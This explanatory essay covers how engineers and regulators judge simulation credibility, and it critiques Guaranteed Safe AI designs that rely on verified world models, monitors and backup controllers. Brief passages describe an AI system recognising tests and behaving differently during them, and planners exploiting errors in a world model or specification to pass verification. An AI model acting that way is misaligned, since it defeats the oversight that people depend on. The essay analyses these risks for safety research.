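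The last step, judging applicability, can matter more than all the others. Suppose engineers validated the model with an empty car, and the track tests agreed with its prediction of 13.5 m. If the question was about a fully loaded car, which needs 14.2 m, the answer is wrong even though the verification and validation contain no mistake. Viceconti and colleagues describe a similar gap in medicine. Engineers may validate a model of how bone changes around a hip implant by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a test bench, then want to use it for patients with varied anatomy who walk on their implants.

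### Grades at NASA and Sandia

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current revision of NASA-STD-7009, also starts from influence and consequence, and rates each on a five-point scale. A simulation has the highest influence if engineers have no test data from the real system or a similar one, and no other model. The worst consequence for people is permanent disability or death. If the braking simulation were the only evidence, it would score highest on both scales, and NASA would consider it a clear candidate for applying the whole standard. With some test data from the real car in real conditions, its influence would drop to the second-lowest level. The project's managers and NASA's technical authority then decide together how far the standard applies.

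NASA grades a model on five factors when its developers finish it, and its results on six more when someone uses it. The factors include the origin of the data, the treatment of uncertainty, the independence of the reviewers and how well the team managed its work. Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4. The table shows how the levels for validation might apply to the car.

| Level | What the model has to agree with | Example for the braking car |
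|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | No comparison |
| 1 | The problem statement, in concept | Experts agree that the model includes the right quantities |
| 2 | Data from a sufficiently similar system | Stops by another car of the same type |
| 3 | Data from the real system in a representative environment | Stops by this car on a test track |
| 4 | Data from the real system over its full range of real conditions | Stops by this car with every kind of load and on every kind of road it will use |

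These levels describe where the data came from and how much of the operating range they cover, but not how closely the model must agree with them. For that, NASA requires at least that the uncertainty intervals around the simulated and measured averages overlap. If the simulation gives 13.5 ± 0.5 m and the track tests give 14.4 ± 0.5 m, the intervals overlap by 10 cm, even though the simulated average is below the 14 m limit and the measured average is above it. Less precise track tests would make the overlap larger and the comparison easier to pass. However, NASA requires each project to define what counts as a favourable comparison, so a project can set a stricter criterion.

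Another of NASA's factors compares the proposed use of a model with earlier ones, to catch the kind of mistake that destroyed the first Ariane 5. A model gets the top level only if the new use is nearly identical to previous ones and falls within the conditions in which engineers validated the model. A braking model validated on dry asphalt therefore loses that level when someone uses it for wet roads, even if its code hasn't changed.

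*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposed a simpler scale for Sandia National Laboratories, which uses simulations to assess nuclear weapons. The scale assigns a level from 0 to 3 to each of six elements: geometry, physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty analysis. At level 0 the assessment relies mostly on personal judgement, and at level 3 independent outside reviewers have formally assessed almost everything.

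Oberkampf and colleagues argue that more detailed physics does not necessarily make a simulation predict better. One reason, given by Viceconti and colleagues, is that a more complex model usually needs more parameters, some of which may be very uncertain. A braking model that includes the temperature of each brake disc might do worse than a simple one if nobody has measured how the discs heat up.

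Oberkampf and colleagues also advise against combining the six scores. A model that scores 3 on everything except validation, where it scores 0, would average 2.5 out of 3 even though nobody has compared it with reality. They found that managers want a summary anyway, and recommend always reporting the minimum and maximum along with the average. NASA also advises against combining its factors.

### What regulators ask for

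The FDA's guidance extends V&V 40, which is implicitly based on validating a model with new, well-controlled bench tests. Pathmanathan lists eight kinds of evidence that a manufacturer can submit, including results in living subjects, comparisons with population-level data, and realistic behaviour that the model wasn't built to produce. The FDA recommends that manufacturers show it their plan before doing the work. A manufacturer that then misses a credibility goal can still argue that its results are adequate.

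That argument depends partly on how close the prediction is to the safety limit. If the braking model may be wrong by up to 1 m, a predicted stopping distance of 11 m is enough to show that the true distance is under 14 m, but a prediction of 13.5 m is not. None of the grades for the model alone can reflect this difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not standalone statistical and machine learning models. It also does not set the level of credibility that a submission needs. By contrast, the handbook that accompanies NASA's standard now includes guidance on applying the standard to AI models (NASA, 2026).

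Transport regulators have adopted similar ideas. The UN's guidelines on test methods for automated driving and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both include a credibility assessment of the *virtual toolchain*, the simulation tools a manufacturer uses to test its vehicles. In aviation, the standard DO-333 allows formal proof to replace some software tests. Such a proof covers only the software, as it did for the trains on Line 14 in Paris.

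### A simulator that replaced animal trials

In 2008, ten years before V&V 40, the FDA accepted a simulator as a substitute for animal trials of devices that control insulin. In type 1 diabetes the body produces too little insulin. An *artificial pancreas* supplies it through a closed loop in which the patient is the plant, or controlled system. A sensor measures glucose, a controller computes a dose, and a pump delivers it.

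*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes the simulator, which was developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. Its equations describe how glucose moves through the stomach, gut and rest of the body, and how insulin acts on it. It also simulates sensor and pump errors. Its developers created 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children by drawing the model's parameters from distributions that describe real patients, and the simulated results agreed with measurements in people. According to *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator runs one patient's day in less than two seconds, so testing a controller for a simulated day on all 300 patients takes under ten minutes.

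If a finished controller keeps all 300 virtual patients safe, and its designers didn't tune it on them, the scenario formula limits its failure rate in the simulated population to 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit doesn't cover errors that all the virtual patients share, and early versions of the simulator had one. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal had the same effect on glucose at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real patients respond to insulin differently over the day, so a controller whose morning dose was wrong for them could have passed on all 300 virtual patients. The 2017 version added this variation within the day, which extended the simulator's valid use from single meals to several meals, as *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* explains.

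The FDA's decision still looks reasonable, because the simulator replaced only the animal trials. A controller that passed in simulation went on to human trials, which could reveal a wrong morning dose. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in patients, and that its uses are testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. If the FDA had accepted the 2008 version in place of human trials, the missing rhythm would have been far more dangerous.

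Other researchers have been less careful about the context of use. Parvinian and colleagues at the FDA reviewed models used to test automatic controllers in critical care. Many models of the heart and circulation were modified versions of older ones, and their users rarely checked whether the earlier validation still held. Several groups, for example, took a model of how blood pressure responds to a drug and changed its parameters to represent more or less sensitive patients, but rarely gave evidence that these patients were physiologically realistic. Another researcher tested a controller that gives fluids on 100 simulated patients, and acknowledged that the model left out fluid lost as urine.

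### Judgement and numerical bounds

The main argument for graded judgement is that many decisions can't wait for a numerical bound. A space agency can't make 299 test landings on Mars before a mission. It has to combine tests on Earth, data from similar spacecraft and expert opinion, and no theorem derives a violation probability from these. When the risk is low, a bound may also not be worth obtaining.

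Grades can also reveal gaps in a team's modelling. Kelly, Rider and colleagues note in *I Don’t Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero* that modelling teams tend to concentrate on what they know best. A team may calibrate its model of one subsystem very carefully and neglect the uncertainty in everything else. A table with a row for each element makes the neglected ones hard to overlook. Kelly and colleagues claim only that the grades show decision-makers how much of a result depends on expert judgement, not that they replace it.

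The weakness is that the grades mostly measure what people did and wrote down. Oberkampf and colleagues state that their scale doesn't assess whether the predictions are accurate enough. NASA says that credibility can't be assessed directly, and that a requirement to record an activity isn't a requirement to do it. A team can therefore meet such a requirement by recording that it didn't do the activity, though this should lower its grade. ESRD, an engineering software company, argues that a model can comply fully with the ASME and NASA standards and still come without any error figure for the decision at hand. ESRD has a commercial interest in the subject, but its description is consistent with the text of the standards.

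V&V 40 also makes each organisation responsible for determining its own risk. NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work* reports that the committee behind the standard intended this. The manufacturer knows its device best, but it also saves money if it rates the risk as low, so the method depends on a regulator who is willing to challenge that rating.

Engineers can still use numbers under the standards. As part of the validation, the engineers of the braking car could report the simulation's largest error over 59 stops at full load, with its confidence level. A reader could then check whether 14 m is enough, which they couldn't do from a validation level of 3.

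An organisation that has graded many models could test whether the grades predict accuracy by comparing them with the errors that later measurements revealed. If models at level 3 turned out to be wrong as often and by as much as models at level 1, the grades would be a record of effort but a poor guide to safety.

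## AI safety designs that rely on verified world models

Standards such as V&V 40 judge a model for one decision about one machine. Some AI researchers want safety proofs for AI systems that might design drugs, write software or run a power grid, and the model in such a proof has to describe much more of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of such designs, which they call *Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each has three components:

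- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee therefore depends on the world model, just as the braking proof depends on an assumed deceleration. Eric Drexler's 2023 *open agency* model similarly separates specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution. In such designs, the checker tests a proposed plan in the world model before anyone carries it out.

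Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance that very capable AI is safe. Test results carry over to deployment only if the inputs there are similar, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Levels of assurance

The framework ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if engineers could build them. The right column shows how each level applies to the braking car.

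| Level | World model | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A policy trained on recorded stops |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the car's next position |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A generator that considers the known formula for stopping distance plausible |
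| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations and ranges that brake engineers have checked one by one |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A stopping distance derived from the physics of tyres and brake pads |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | "The software never commands more than 2 m/s²" |

These levels describe how people built and checked a model, but none of them sets a limit on its prediction error. NASA's validation levels have the same weakness.

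Level 4 uses a relation much like the simulation relation between plant and model, in which the simplified model must be able to match any behaviour of the detailed physics. But the detailed physics is itself a theory, so the proof connects two models, and someone still has to measure the state of the real tyres.

Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Randomised tests, including domain randomization, are at level 3. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to check is at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A level 10 proof based on a level 1 world model would be flawless but establish little about the real world, so Oberkampf's advice to report the lowest score along with the average applies here too.

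### What the framework asks of the world model

For Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to be complete. Where feasible, it should *over-approximate* these effects, which means allowing at least everything that could really happen. It should also represent both *Bayesian* uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, like a known distribution of brake strengths, and *Knightian* uncertainty, which doesn't. For Knightian uncertainty, the proof has to cover a whole set of possibilities, such as a disturbance set.

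They also show how doubt about the model could enter the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

An AI system that acts once per second for a year takes about 31.5 million steps, and a 99% guarantee for that year requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 3 in 10 billion. Engineers would have to watch the model make correct predictions for about 300 years to establish this with 95% confidence from observation alone. The bound is pessimistic because many model errors do no harm, but tightening it requires showing which errors are harmless.

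### The dispute over accuracy

Sceptics object that physical models and measurements are far too poor to support strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. A model that predicts how a new virus affects people would need to represent human bodies and their current state. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life was an achievement, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. Self-driving cars are a far easier case, but after years of heavy investment there is still no proof that they won't crash.

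Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. With the three-part design, he says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone now has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. He likes formal verification as one method among several but objects to papers that claim too much for it.

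He describes the structure of the argument correctly, but moving a problem can still be useful. The braking proof replaced the question "does this car ever hit the wall?" with "do the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² within 0.1 s?", which an engineer can test on a track. This helps less when the new question is as hard as the old one. For example, "does the model of human biology cover every way this molecule could cause harm?" is hardly easier to answer than "is this molecule safe?"

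Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and making assumptions explicit lets outsiders challenge them. But it is only a first step, since the assumptions in the Warsaw and 737 MAX cases were explicit and still false.

They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But carrying out a dangerous plan and proving a system safe require different knowledge. A driver who wants to hit a wall only needs to know roughly where it is and can correct the steering on the way. A proof that a car never hits the wall needs a lower limit on its braking strength under all conditions. An AI could therefore be dangerous with a model that is much too crude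 for a safety proof.

### Whether a conservative model is enough

The most important reply is that the world model can be inaccurate as long as it is conservative. Robust controllers support this, since they are safe for a range of models even though nobody knows which one is right.

But the range has to include the real system, and data alone can't prove that it does. A range wide enough to be credible may also rule out every useful action, and this problem is worst when the model includes people.

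Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from a car's path and might run into it at 3 m/s. The pedestrian could be in the car's path after 0.67 s. If the specification says that the car must have stopped by then, and its brakes deliver 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s, it may pass at no more than

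$$4 \times (0.67 - 0.1) \approx 2.3\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 8 km/h. A car that obeyed this rule would crawl along every busy street. Engineers could instead assume that people on the pavement stay there. The car could then drive normally, but the proof wouldn't cover a child who runs after a ball.

A self-driving car might be provably safe only under assumptions about other people. Suppose it follows another car at 10 m/s, and the proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The car in front then needs at least 6.25 m to stop, and the car behind needs at most 13.5 m, so a gap of 7.25 m is enough. If the car in front hits a parked lorry and stops almost instantly, the assumption is false and the second car may crash too. The proof is still valuable because it rules out collisions in ordinary braking and shows a regulator which assumption to examine.

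For an AI system that talks to people, the sets of possible outcomes become much larger. A person who reads a message might ignore it, misunderstand it or use it to plan a crime. If the world model treats every reaction as possible, the verifier can't approve any message under a specification that forbids all harm.

### Whether monitoring, design and physics can close the gap

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they appear, handing control to a trustworthy backup. They acknowledge that simply switching the system off may be unsafe, for instance in a moving car. In their self-driving car example, the backup system has a smaller core specification, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This design is essentially the Simplex architecture with a ModelPlex-style plant monitor.

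Switching to a backup controller works only if enough time and margin remain for a safe response when the monitor detects an error. The F-16 that recovered automatically met these conditions. An AI system that releases a modified bacterium or publishes a dangerous method may not, because the harm could appear months later and no backup controller can undo the release.

They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or shut down. This makes the proof easier and limits how far prediction errors can grow. However, the consequences of an action can outlast the approval period.

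Another reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Paris Metro line 14 and the CompCert compiler support this, and so do some of the framework's more modest examples, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Proving that a machine's software rejects every sequence on a list doesn't require simulating a human body, so the objection about biology doesn't apply there, though it does apply to their more ambitious example of an AI that verifies for any sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit.

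Even the modest version of such a design depends on the physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They would therefore extend the proofs to sensors and processors and include a way to reveal tampering. This would remove some assumptions, but someone would still have to check that the manufactured chip matches the one described in the proof.

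Missing laws of physics are rarely the problem, so the last reply, that physics already has laws accurate enough for everything an AI system is likely to do on Earth, doesn't help much even if it is right. Nobody needed new fundamental physics to explain the loss of the first Ariane 5 or the two landers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a perfect theory of physics isn't enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

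Knowing the physical laws that govern a system allows some proofs without a full simulation. For example, a frictionless oscillator's total energy stays constant, which limits its motion forever. Barrier functions use the same kind of reasoning. But each proof requires someone to find a suitable quantity, such as the oscillator's energy, and nobody knows one for a human brain or an economy.

### Planners that exploit errors in the model

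A capable planner can make a small modelling error much more dangerous. Suppose that for one plan in a million, the world model wrongly predicts that the plan is safe and will work better than any plan that really is safe. Picking a plan at random gives a one-in-a-million chance of choosing such a plan, but a planner that examines 3 million plans drawn independently at random and picks the one with the best prediction has a 95% chance of choosing one.

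This is related to the simulation optimization bias, in which a policy scores too well in the simulators used to select it. It can happen without a malicious planner. In the robot arm experiments by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary optimiser produced an unstable controller because the model lacked a delay, even though the model had fitted every recorded test.

Testing the world model on random plans gives little protection. If engineers tried 299 random plans, there would be a 99.97% chance that none revealed the error. A planner that searches ten times as many plans needs a model with a tenth of the errors to keep the risk about the same, so the required accuracy rises as AI systems become more capable.

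A true worst-case bound allows for the real outcome of every possible action, so the planner cannot find a dangerous plan that passes verification, however long it searches. But the bound has to hold everywhere, including in situations where nobody has collected data. The planner may choose plans that lead to those situations because no data contradict the model's optimistic predictions there.

The safety specification can have similar loopholes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for it. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This reduces the incentive to exploit errors in the specification. But the planner may still search hard for the most profitable plan among those that pass, and this search also favours plans that pass because of an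 error.

Robotics engineers can usually respond by collecting more data from the machine, as Liu and colleagues did with the arm. This isn't possible for every proposed use of Guaranteed Safe AI. One of the framework's examples is an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, and there is only one climate to test them on. People also change their behaviour in response to an AI system, so data from before its release may not describe the world afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume such a change.

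### A proposal for learned world models that can be verified

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an AI agent should learn its world model and have it verified at the same time. One example is a warehouse robot that delivers packages and has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds that a rarely used shortcut promises a high reward. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the robot has never encountered drive there.

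The proposed remedy estimates the model's error separately for different parts of the environment and updates the estimates as the robot collects data. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would plan only as far ahead as the local error allows. A related method keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one in all of them. According to Delgrange, existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

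This addresses the right problem, because an average error for the whole warehouse would hide the shortcut. But the robot can measure its error only where it has been. Elsewhere, it needs an assumption about how quickly the error can grow with distance from the data, like the slope limit $S$ for the camera in the CARLA tests. Refusing to certify unfamiliar places is safe, but then someone has to explore them before the robot can use them.

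For entirely new situations, Delgrange suggests having a language model write a small world model as a program. A verifier would check the program and report counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program after further observations. The verifier can find contradictions in the program and violations of the specification, but it can't detect that the program leaves out a forklift. If the same language model also proposed the plans, it might fail to account for the forklift in the plans as well.

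Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. It acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent and that errors could grow over repeated revisions.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, summarise research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They conclude that quantitative and formal verification can't yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems, though further work may make this practical. Dalrymple contributed to the document, and three of his co-authors, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, helped plan it. Advocates and sceptics therefore disagree more about how far these methods can go than about what they can do now.

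### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas might have come from Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. The programme's tools were meant for controlling *cyber-physical systems*, such as power grids, in which software steers physical processes.

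In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the abilities that a specialised team was supposed to develop, so the agency stopped selecting that team. It also widened the toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. One reason for the change was that results come faster in information technology.

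In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current director, Ammann, confirms the change. Ammann writes that £18 million meant for machine learning went to the toolkit instead, and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme plans to start with cybersecurity and move to energy, transport, medical devices and other physical applications as the tools mature, but it is due to end in late 2027.

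For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together. The plans also include tools to help people find hidden assumptions, and checks of whether new observations fit the world model. These are sensible responses to problems engineers have met in robotics, but neither the interview nor the thesis reports a test of a verified controller on a physical system.

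The reasons given for the change of direction were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees fail to transfer. But the programme's first results will now probably come from a field where the second premise is easier to satisfy. A firewall's surroundings consist largely of messages in a known format, so a proof can cover every possible message, but there is no comparable list of everything that could happen to a power grid.

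Both documents cite HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann reports that the programme's verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence from real hardware, but it concerns attacks on software. It does not show that the helicopter would fly safely in a storm, which depends on its rotors, its sensors and the wind.
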